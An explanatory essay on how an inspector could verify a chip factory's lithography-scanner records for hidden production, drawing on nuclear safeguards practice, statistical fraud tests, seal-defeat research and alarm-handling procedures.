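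Invented data is often too smooth. With 1,000 independent readings, an inspector can estimate the size of the noise to within about 2 per cent, and so would notice if a forger had made it 10 per cent too small. Invented records also show too few breakdowns. If a scanner normally stops unexpectedly three times a week, it has about a 5 per cent chance of running for a week without such a stop, and about a 6 in a million chance of running for four weeks. If a host kept reusing the records of one good week, they would also leave out gas refills and cleaning.

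Drift is harder to imitate. A scanner's lens absorbs a little of the light passing through it, warms up and changes focus slightly, an effect called lens heating. The scanner corrects for this, and an inspector could ask for the corrections. Suppose, as a guess, that the lens closes 63 per cent of the gap to its final temperature every ten minutes. After an idle hour, it should have lost more than 99 per cent of the heat it gained from exposures. If the log shows an idle hour but the next batch starts with a correction at half its usual final value, the scanner was probably exposing wafers about seven minutes earlier.

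Lens heating also depends on how much of the reticle is transparent. A host that relabelled an AI chip's reticle as a phone chip's might leave lens-heating corrections that don't fit the phone chip's pattern. Slower drifts, such as the one in the laser's voltage, should follow wear. Nobody appears to have published tests of this kind for forged scanner records.

These tests catch invented records better than edited ones. If a host deleted one batch in fifty from a real week of records, the remaining noise and faults would be genuine and the drift would be almost right. The tests could also fail if the host was already cheating when the inspector collected the supposedly genuine records, because both sets would then be forged.

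### The balance for a scanner

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's books with a material balance. They add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what remains. The result should be zero, apart from measurement error. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) extends this to any reading that a model can predict, using the residual, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction.

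For a scanner, the exposure record supplies the predictions:

pulse residual = pulses counted − (passes recorded × pulses per pass) − calibration pulses
wafer residual = wafers coated − passes recorded
energy residual = energy used − energy the recorded hours should need
parts residual = pulses implied by worn parts − pulses recorded

On an EUV machine, the number of tin droplets the laser hits replaces the number of pulses. The wafer residual uses a neighbouring machine, the track, which coats each wafer with photoresist before the scanner exposes it and develops the pattern afterwards. The track should therefore handle one wafer for each pass, apart from test wafers that the scanner never exposes.

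The table below shows an invented week in which an immersion scanner makes 30,000 passes but the host records only 24,000. The electricity row uses the earlier guess that a DUV scanner draws 170 kilowatts when running and 130 when idle.

| Evidence | Record implies | Measurement shows | Gap in passes | How clear the gap is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses | 769 million | 955 million | 6,000 | Clear, even if calibration is uncertain by 900 passes |
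| Wafers coated | 24,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | Clear, if the track's count is genuine |
| Electricity | 87 running hours | 109 running hours | 6,000 | Doubtful, since a 10-kilowatt error in idle power is worth 4,000 passes |
| Amplifier chambers | 0.77 billion pulses of wear | 0.96 billion | 6,000 | Invisible in a week, and one extra 30-billion-pulse chamber after three years |

The host owns the track and can edit its log as easily as the scanner's, so the count from the track can be false even though it looks the most exact. A pulse count from the inspector's own sealed detector is better evidence. The slow evidence from parts matters most when the host has falsified everything inside the factory.

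### How many weeks it takes

A host that hid a fifth of its production would be easy to catch. Suppose instead that it hides 2 per cent of its passes, and that the weekly pulse residual varies at random with a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, so about two thirds of honest weeks fall within 1.5 per cent of the average. One week's data would show very little, but averaging many weeks partly cancels the random errors.

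The inspector sets the alarm so that an honest scanner triggers it in one test out of a thousand. Under the normal distribution, this puts the threshold at 3.09 standard deviations. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the hidden share has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The number of weeks needed is:

weeks = ((3.09 + 1.645) × 1.5 ÷ 2)² = 12.6

With 13 weeks of data, the random error of the average is 1.5 ÷ √13, or 0.42 per cent, and the alarm goes off at about 1.3 per cent. By then, the host would have hidden about 7,700 passes on a busy scanner that makes 1.55 million a year, enough for nearly 100 finished wafers at 80 passes each. If it hid only 1 per cent, detection would take four times as long, about a year.

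Instead of waiting for the end of a fixed period, the inspector can use a running test called Page's cusum. The total starts at zero. Each week the inspector adds that week's residual in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Residuals of 0.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1 give totals of 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 3.1. If the alarm is set at 5, honest records would trigger it about once in 18 years. Records that hide 2 per cent would trigger it after about seven weeks on average, though some frauds of that size would take much longer to detect.

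Burr and colleagues say that no test is best for every pattern of loss. A plain sum works best if the host steals the same amount every week, while Page's test suits a theft that starts and stops. In their simulation of a plant with 14 series of residuals, testing the largest one worked better when the loss came from one place, and testing the average worked better when the loss was spread out. A factory with 20 scanners would need both tests, because a host could hide everything on one machine or a little on each.

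Large plants also have large errors. Burr and colleagues consider a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with an error of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kilograms. To be detected 95 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a loss has to be 3.3 times the error. The paper gives this loss as 92 kilograms, although 3.3 × 24 is 79. Either figure is about ten times the 8 kilograms that inspectors treat as a significant quantity. If an inspector could measure a 20-scanner factory equally well, the factory could hide about 300,000 passes a year under the same rule, enough for 3,800 finished wafers.

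More data does not remove a constant, or systematic, error. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) shows that over n measurements, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the sum is n times the random variance plus n² times the systematic variance. Suppose the weekly random error is 1.5 per cent and the inspector's conversion from pulses to passes is uncertain by 1 per cent. The error of the average is then 1.08 per cent after 13 weeks and still 1.0 per cent after ten years. The inspector would catch the host as reliably as in the first example only if the host hid about 4.7 per cent.

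A constant bias that the inspector cannot explain can hide the same amount of production indefinitely. If 3 per cent of the pulses could have been used either for calibration or for making wafers, the host can make wafers with them every year. The inspector can still detect a change by comparing a machine with its own past, because the constant error cancels out. But if the host was already cheating when the comparison began, the baseline includes the fraud.

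### The plutonium that was too old

The best-known case of physical evidence contradicting a state's records comes from nuclear inspection. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how samples from the plant contradicted this.

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians had handled the purified plutonium. Some of that plutonium is plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 shows how long ago the separation took place. There should be about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. The samples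 pointed to three separation campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 than the declared product, although both should have come from the same rods. This implied that the North had processed other fuel. A further calculation suggested that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than the North claimed.

North Korea attributed some of this to waste from a 1975 experiment mixing with the newer waste, and said the inspectors had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the ones in the glove boxes. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, the IAEA presented its findings to North Korea's atomic energy minister and asked for access to a suspect building.

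The samples proved that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. Albright gives an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms for the main reactor when intelligence information is included. North Korea refused the inspections that might have settled the question. In 2008 it declared 30.8 kilograms for its whole programme, when observers had expected about 40, according to Global Security Newswire.

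An inspector who found electrodes too worn for their recorded pulse count would be in a similar position. The wear could show that the record was false, but the estimate of hidden production would depend on which explanation for the wear the inspector believed. The americium evidence worked because North Korea had left physical traces that its paperwork didn't account for, a mistake that a host with a scanner could learn from.

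### Comparing each machine with its neighbours

The network that monitors for nuclear tests protects its data with signatures and locked vaults. According to Sandia, analysts also routinely watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. *Waveform data processing and analysis*, from the test-ban organisation CTBTO, explains that more than one station typically records an event, and that the next step is to work out which signals belong together. A seismic wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second should reach a station 800 kilometres away after 100 seconds and one 1,600 kilometres away after 200. A forged signal at one station would have to fit the arrival times at all the others.

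Scanners in one factory also share disturbances. A small earthquake shakes every wafer stage, a dip in the mains affects every power supply, and a change in air pressure can shift every scanner's focus. If 19 scanners log a tremor at 03:12:40 and the twentieth does not, the twentieth's log may be a recording from another day. Seismometers in neighbouring countries would record many of the same earthquakes, so the inspector could check the whole factory against instruments that the host doesn't own. The host could add tremors to a live simulation, but it would have to add them almost immediately and in the right form for every machine. Nobody appears to have tried comparing disturbances across scanner logs in this way.

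Missing data can also be informative. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia released radioactive material. Russia hosts seven of the network's radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that some of them stopped transmitting two days after the explosion, and that only two were sending data by 13 August. Russia blamed "communication and network issues" and said that sending the data was voluntary.

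Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. As a rough illustration, if each of the seven stations independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given week, the chance that at least five would fail in the same week is about 6 in a million.

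That rules out coincidence, but not a shared cause. A fault in a common network could silence five stations at once, and Russia said roughly this had happened. The location of the silent stations is better evidence against that explanation. Michael Schöppner, a risk scientist in Vienna, told DW that they might be the ones in the path of air from the accident. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis said in The Independent that the monitoring network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. A chip factory has no comparable stations monitoring it from other countries, so a host that silenced all its recorders together would hide much more.

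### Synthetic sensor data

A host can now forge a log by training a generative model on years of real readings and using it to produce new ones with similar noise and drift. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these forgeries can be detected, but not reliably.

Hou and colleagues studied models that forecast a series one step at a time, feeding each forecast back in as data. The forecasts tend to fall near the middle of the predicted range. Each one makes the next range a little narrower, so the invented series becomes more predictable as it goes on, while a real one does not. Their detector uses a forecasting model to measure the uncertainty at each point in a series. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 45 per cent of fakes on kinds of data that the forecasting model had trained on, and 29 per cent on unfamiliar data.

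Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift*, Soi, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on real series and on fakes from one such model. It was almost perfect at spotting more fakes from the same model. Against three models it had not seen, it caught an average of 57 per cent of fakes at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, but only 10 to 20 per cent of those from the model with the best output. Detection also fell from 65 per cent for series of 32 readings to 45 per cent for series of 128.

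Another detection method works well on images. A diffusion model reconstructs its own output more accurately than real data, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. With images, a large general model can stand in for the one the forger used. Nobody has an equivalent for time series, and in tests the method caught almost none of the fakes from unfamiliar models. A host could train a private model on its own scanners' records, and the inspector would never see it.

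The inspector has much more data than these tests used, so even a weak detector could be useful. Suppose a detector flags only 10 per cent of fake segments and 1 per cent of genuine ones. In a log of 1,000 segments, it would flag about 100 if the log were fake and about 10 if it were genuine, a difference that is easy to see. This depends on knowing the false alarm rate for that particular scanner. Neither team tested scanner data, and Soi and colleagues say nobody has explored whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another.

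Statistical tests are a weak defence against a good generator of fake pulses if the host has to falsify only one record. Fabrication is harder if the pulses also have to match a real electricity bill, the wear on the real electrodes and a random number the inspector sent that morning.

### Checks that share a controller

Agreement between two records is evidence that they are genuine only if the host would have had to falsify them separately. The exposure record, the dose log and the lens corrections all pass through the scanner's workstation. A host that controls the workstation can generate all three from one invented schedule, and they will agree. The vendor's remote pulse count has the same weakness if it comes from the laser's controller.

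Suppose the host has a 10 per cent chance of falsifying any one check without leaving a trace. With three independent checks, its chance of deceiving the inspector would fall to 0.1 per cent. If all three came from one controller, the chance would still be 10 per cent.

An inspector should therefore count points of control instead of instruments. A scanner safeguard might have eight checks:

- the exposure record, dose log and lens corrections, from the scanner's workstation
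- the track's and the etching tool's wafer counts, from the factory database
- the sealed pulse detector and the power meter, if both report through one module
- the wear on returned parts, from a laboratory abroad

These are at most four independent checks, or three if the host can also write to the workstation through the factory network.

Less obvious links matter too, such as the factory's shared time server. Two of the inspector's devices may use the same chip, software library or kind of seal, so one successful attack would defeat both. Haddal and colleagues point out that safeguards equipment has few buyers, so an adversary can often tell from an order who will use the equipment and tamper with it in transit. Buying the detector and the meter from different suppliers, and giving them separate keys and separate connections to the inspector, would cost little compared with a scanner.

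Records can share errors without any cheating. If two pulse counters each have a 1.5 per cent random error, averaging their readings reduces the error to about 1.1 per cent when the errors are independent, but does not reduce it when both errors come from the same unsteady signal. In the simulations by Burr and colleagues, the overall material balance was strongly correlated with the 13 other series, so the alarm thresholds had to allow for this correlation.

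### A host that knows the tests

A capable host would build a simulator of its own factory, run the inspector's tests on the output, and correct the simulator until the output passed. Burr and colleagues describe a nuclear equivalent, in which a thief could replace plutonium solution in a tank with another liquid of the right density. The level and density gauges would show no change, and the plant might be back to normal before the next monthly measurement of the plutonium itself.

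Each extra check makes the simulation harder. Eight records form 28 pairs that have to agree, and a ninth adds eight more. The host also has to keep the false records separate from the true ones that its engineers use, and many people would know about the forgery. The forgery must also pass tests that haven't been invented yet, since an inspector who keeps the records can test them again years later.

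Once a host had a simulator that worked for one scanner, copying it to 20 would take much less work than building it. The host might also avoid needing a simulator by relabelling reticles or using an undeclared scanner, since both leave the declared machines' pulse and wafer counts true.

Keeping the tests secret would make it harder to tune the simulation to pass them, but a secret test is as hard to use in a dispute as the evidence that American officials withheld in June 2026. The inspector could instead publish a hash of each test and its threshold before seeing the data. If a test raised an alarm, the inspector would reveal it, and anyone could confirm that it predated the accusation.

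A host that knows the threshold could still be caught hiding less than that. In the 13-week test, a host that hid 1 per cent to stay under the 1.3 per cent alarm would trigger it about a quarter of the time, because random errors would sometimes push the average over. An annual test with the same false alarm rate would catch the same host about 95 per cent of the time. Hiding half a per cent would be fairly safe for a year, and would gain the host about 100 finished wafers per scanner.

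Surprise measurements are a direct way to check for simulated records. Bonner and colleagues describe how inspectors measure randomly selected items in nuclear plants to see whether the operator has falsified its figures. They compare their results with the operator's item by item and look for a trend in the differences. The test-ban network also sends samples from its stations to outside laboratories for a second measurement. According to the CTBTO, the choice of laboratory is generally random, and the country hosting the station may rule out no more than 25 per cent of them. A scanner agreement could use the same rule for returned mirrors and laser chambers.

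Inside the factory, the inspector could choose random hours for an independent pulse count. If the host cheated for one hour a day, ten random hours would have a 35 per cent chance of including a false one, and 50 hours would have an 88 per cent chance. But a host that saw the inspector arrive could stop cheating. A sealed detector that records all the time would avoid this problem, because the inspector could choose which hours to examine after the host had committed to a log.

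## Testing the arrangement and handling alarms

Independent devices help an inspector only if they work as designed and both sides have agreed what to do when the devices' readings conflict. Suppose a factory has ten immersion scanners, each making 30,000 passes a week. The host reports nine of them honestly but declares only 24,000 passes for scanner 7. The missing 6,000 are enough for 75 finished wafers a week at 80 passes each, or 3,900 a year. This is a fifth of one machine's output but only 2 per cent of the factory's. Errors in a factory-wide total could easily hide it, so the inspector has to check each scanner separately.

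Each scanner has a sealed module that copies the pulse energy signal, signs a chained log and sends a heartbeat every minute. A sealed detector on the beam tube also counts pulses and has its own key and connection. The inspector sends the module a random number every hour, checks the log daily, compares the two pulse counts weekly, and visits every three months.

| What the host does | What catches it | How soon | What the host must defeat as well |
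|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entries | Hash chain and signatures | Within a day | The module's key, and hashes the inspector already holds |
| Deletes entries | Entry count in the heartbeat | Within a day | The heartbeats, whose absence raises an alarm |
| Replays old reports | The inspector's random number | Within an hour | The module's key |
| Fabricates reports | Signature check | On arrival | The module's key, then the detector's count |
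| Feeds the module false signals | Sealed detector | At the weekly comparison | The detector's count and, less certainly, the power meter |
| Runs the scanner with the module off or bypassed | Missing heartbeats if off, the detector if bypassed | Minutes if off, up to a week if bypassed | The detector |

A host that extracted the module's key could forge reports from then on, and the inspector might not notice the opened enclosure until the next visit. But the detector's count would still include the 6,000 missing passes, so the host would have to defeat the detector as well.

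These times are for a large fraud. If the host hid only 2 per cent of scanner 7's passes, detection would take about 13 weeks. The parts ledger would hardly help detect even the larger fraud, because scanner 7 would use one extra amplifier chamber in three years while the factory used about 48. None of these devices would expose an undeclared eleventh scanner or a reticle that the host had mislabelled before the module signed the entry.

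### Acceptance tests

Both sides want to be the last to handle a device before it goes into service, since whoever has it last could alter it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution for equipment that checks declarations about nuclear material. The two sides design the device together, and the host examines several identical copies until satisfied that none will leak the host's secrets. The inspector picks one copy at random to use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares, then test the chosen device together.

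MacArthur and colleagues also rule out secret keys and any "black box" that one side supplies. A scanner module must hold a secret key, but it can generate that key after the selection, while both parties watch. Until then, either side can open any copy and compare its circuits and code with the agreed design.

Suppose a manufacturer under the host's influence delivers 40 modules. Ten go onto scanners, ten go to the inspector's laboratory and 20 become spares. If the host has rigged one module, there is a one in four chance that it ends up on a scanner and a one in four chance that the inspector examines it. If the host has rigged four, the chance that at least one reaches a scanner and none reaches the laboratory is still about 25 per cent, but the chance that the laboratory receives at least one rises to 70 per cent. The host therefore gains nothing by rigging four modules instead of one.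 The parts are cheap, so the inspector could order 60 modules and dismantle 30, which would give it an even chance of finding a single rigged one.

These odds depend on inspectors choosing devices at random. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Questions*, consulted a psychologist and research on stage magic, and warned that a host could swap a chosen device during a distraction such as a fire alarm. The host could also steer the choice by putting inspectors under time pressure and making some copies easier to reach. They recommend sealing each device as soon as the inspector has chosen it. Inspectors could also choose serial numbers by rolling dice, so that ease of access doesn't affect the choice.

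Before field installation, the IAEA typically runs unattended systems at its headquarters for 90 days, to match the time between visits. According to Haddal and colleagues, an independent third party also reviews each design for weaknesses, through a different country's support programme from the one that developed it. They recommend a new review after any modification. A scanner module should go through both the 90-day run and the independent review, then a trial on a working scanner.

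The parties should then pay two teams to attack the arrangement. One would try to hide 1,000 passes on a test scanner for a month without raising an alarm. The other, working for the host, would try to make the module stop the scanner, leak a process setting or report passes that never happened. Both teams would need plenty of spare modules, the full design and months to prepare, since a real host would have all three.

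### What attacks on nuclear seals found

The best evidence for paying people to attack the arrangement comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where a team spent some 15 years defeating seals. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that the team defeated all 244 designs it studied in detail. A seal counted as defeated if someone could remove and reattach it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without being detected by the usual inspection. The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person a median of 43 seconds and $5 of tools and supplies. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of the attack. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

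About 19 per cent of these seals played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to *Cargo Security Issues* (2006), slides on the same research. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, add that many monitoring devices had either no tamper detection or "remarkably unsophisticated" tamper detection.

Only 7 per cent of the 393 attacks had passed rigorous blind tests on real users or inspectors, and for 34 per cent the team relied on its own judgement. The figures may therefore overstate how easily an attacker could fool an alert inspector. But a host with three months between visits has far more than 43 seconds. Johnston says 60 per cent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals. Inspectors should practise on seals that someone has already attacked.

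Johnston's team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that disappears when the seal is opened. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of opening, which an intruder can erase or hide. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no such evidence to hide and doesn't know the secret that would have to be put back. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. A scanner module that erases its signing key when opened works on the same principle.

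The IAEA's process for authorising equipment now includes a vulnerability assessment, according to its *Safeguards Glossary*. The US government laboratory PNNL (2010) describes putting the assessors on the design team so that they find flaws before the design is final. The IAEA got an improved adhesive seal this way, though the method costs more and delays deployment.

The IAEA was slower to replace its metal cap seal, which had been in use for over 45 years. In 2022 it was piloting a successor that inspectors can check on the spot, and planned to use it more widely from 2023. Security was only one reason for the change. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), all from the agency, write in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the IAEA had to balance security against cost and ease of use. Scanner seals would face the same pressures, so an agreement should set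 a replacement date for each design before anyone knows of a flaw in it.

### From an alarm to a finding

In the IAEA glossary, a problem starts as an "implementation issue", meaning anything that needs clarification. A discrepancy is an inconsistency between records, or between records and what inspectors or their devices observe. An anomaly is more serious, such as refused access, evidence of tampering or a large unexplained difference in the material balance.

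A scanner agreement could use similar steps, ending in a finding either that the record is false or that the inspector can't verify it. The time limits in the table are suggestions. The 24-hour figure for the visit follows the usual minimum notice for access under the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

| Alarm | Innocent causes | Time to explain | Follow-up check | When it becomes a finding |
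|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing heartbeat | Network fault, failed module | 24 hours | Recover the stored entries and compare the gap with the detector's count | No valid entries arrive and the month's outages exceed the allowance |
| Failed signature | Damaged file, expired certificate, faulty update | 3 days | Request the entries again and send the module a new random number | The module answers correctly, but the entries contradict hashes the inspector already holds |
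| Broken seal | Maintenance accident, ageing, poor fitting | Report at once, explain within 7 days | Visit at 24 hours' notice, replace the seal and module, and examine the old ones in a laboratory | The laboratory finds deliberate opening, or the host concealed the break |
| Large residual | Slower layer, extra calibration, drifting detector | 14 days | Watch the disputed layers print, with a second detector attached | The gap remains after the new measurement |

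Broken seals need careful handling because seals can fail without tampering. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that turns black when air gets in. Of 83 made for testing, one darkened by itself and four more darkened when the testers inserted the wire. Later versions could darken enough within three to four months to look tampered with, so an inspector on a three-month schedule might find several "broken" seals in an honest factory. Under IAEA practice, the agency should hear about an accidental break "by the fastest means available". A host that reports promptly therefore deserves more credit than one that waits for the inspector to notice.

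On scanner 7, the first weekly comparison would show 186 million unexplained pulses. Calibration uncertainty might account for 28 million of them. Suppose the host blames a new layer that needs a slow scan. The inspector visits, watches that layer print and counts about 31,000 pulses a pass, the usual number, so the explanation fails. A second detector agrees with the first, which rules out drift. If the investigation took the full 14 days, the host would have hidden 18,000 passes by the end of the third week, enough for 225 finished wafers. An agreement could add these wafers to the host's declared production.

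The finding that a record can't be verified matters because a host may never give the inspector enough evidence to prove fraud. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in a letter of 29 January that, without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. According to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), Iran replied that threats and "acts of aggression" had made normal safeguards unworkable. The agency did not have to show that this reason was false, because its glossary counts the inability to reach a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason". But other governments still have to decide what such a finding means, and they may disagree.

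### Outage allowances and deliberate faults

A host could take advantage of this by causing frequent small faults until everyone treated gaps in the record as normal. An outage allowance would limit these gaps without forcing the inspector to prove intent. Nobody appears to have published a percentage for such an allowance. The nearest standard is that an unattended device should work without failure through a whole inspection period, for example three months. It comes from Richter (2008), *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives*, a chapter on the website of ESARDA, a European association for safeguards research.

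A reasonable starting point would be 2 per cent of each month for each scanner:

30 days × 24 hours × 0.02 = 14.4 hours

At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner could make 3,960 passes in that time. If nothing else recorded them, the host would gain about 50 finished wafers a month, or nearly 600 a year. So the allowance should cover only hours when the sealed detector was still counting, which lets the inspector fill the gap with the detector's count. Hours when neither device was recording would count as full production from the first minute. The detector can't show which product the scanner printed, so passes during an outage should count as production of the restricted chip unless the host can show otherwise.

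The host should not be able to pool the allowance for unrecorded time across scanners or save it up. Ten scanners would have a combined 144 hours a month, enough for six days of unrecorded work on one of them. A network fault would not use up the allowance if the module stored its entries and sent them later. But a failed module would use it up in 14 hours, probably before an inspector could arrive, so each scanner should have a second module fitted and sealed in advance.

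To recognise deliberate faults, the inspector needs to know how often the modules fail without tampering. If ten modules ran for the 90-day laboratory test without failing, each would probably fail less than once per 300 days of operation on average. The ten in the factory should then average no more than about three failures between visits. Even at that rate, eight or more failures would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. A factory may be hotter or vibrate more than a laboratory, so the inspector should also compare the factory's failure rate with that of identical modules in other countries.

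The timing of the faults could also point to tampering. If outages struck at random, the chance that at least eight out of ten would fall in the busiest quarter of the month's hours is about 1 in 2,400. Two devices that each failed 2 per cent of the time, independently, would both be down for only about 17 minutes a month on average. A power cut could disable both at once, but the IAEA fits its surveillance cameras with batteries that keep them running for extended periods. Similar batteries would keep the recorders running when a power cut stopped the scanner.

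### Protecting the host

Even an honest host will sometimes set off an alarm. If the weekly pulse test has a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, ten scanners will undergo 520 tests a year and produce a false alarm about every two years. A single residual should therefore lead to a request for an explanation, and the inspector should accuse the host only after a new measurement. Hauck and colleagues point out that false accusations can provoke a backlash from local interest groups, so the public in the host country also needs reason to trust the equipment.

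The host should keep a copy of everything the modules send. Its experts should be present when a laboratory opens a suspect seal or module, and the two sides should agree on a second laboratory to hold in reserve. If the inspector withheld the evidence for a finding, as American officials did in June 2026, the agreement could void the finding.

The host also needs protection in case a monitoring device disrupts its machines. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, note that an inspected state can insist on understanding and approving any monitoring hardware in its nuclear facilities. If IAEA equipment causes an incident, the operator will ask the agency to remove it, investigate and correct the problem. A chipmaker would want at least the same protections, plus a trial of the module on one scanner before accepting it on the other nine.

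The trial would have to last months. If a scanner normally stops unexpectedly three times a week, it should stop about 39 times in 13 weeks. A module that caused one extra stop a week would raise this to 52. Without the module, the scanner would stop 52 or more times in only about 3 per cent of 13-week periods. A shorter trial could easily miss the effect.

A dishonest host could abuse the right of removal by blaming the module whenever it wanted a week without records. The detector should therefore stay in place, and the host should have to hand over the removed module for joint examination. If the module was at fault, the inspector would pay for the lost production, up to 6,600 passes a day. If not, every hour without the module would count as full production.
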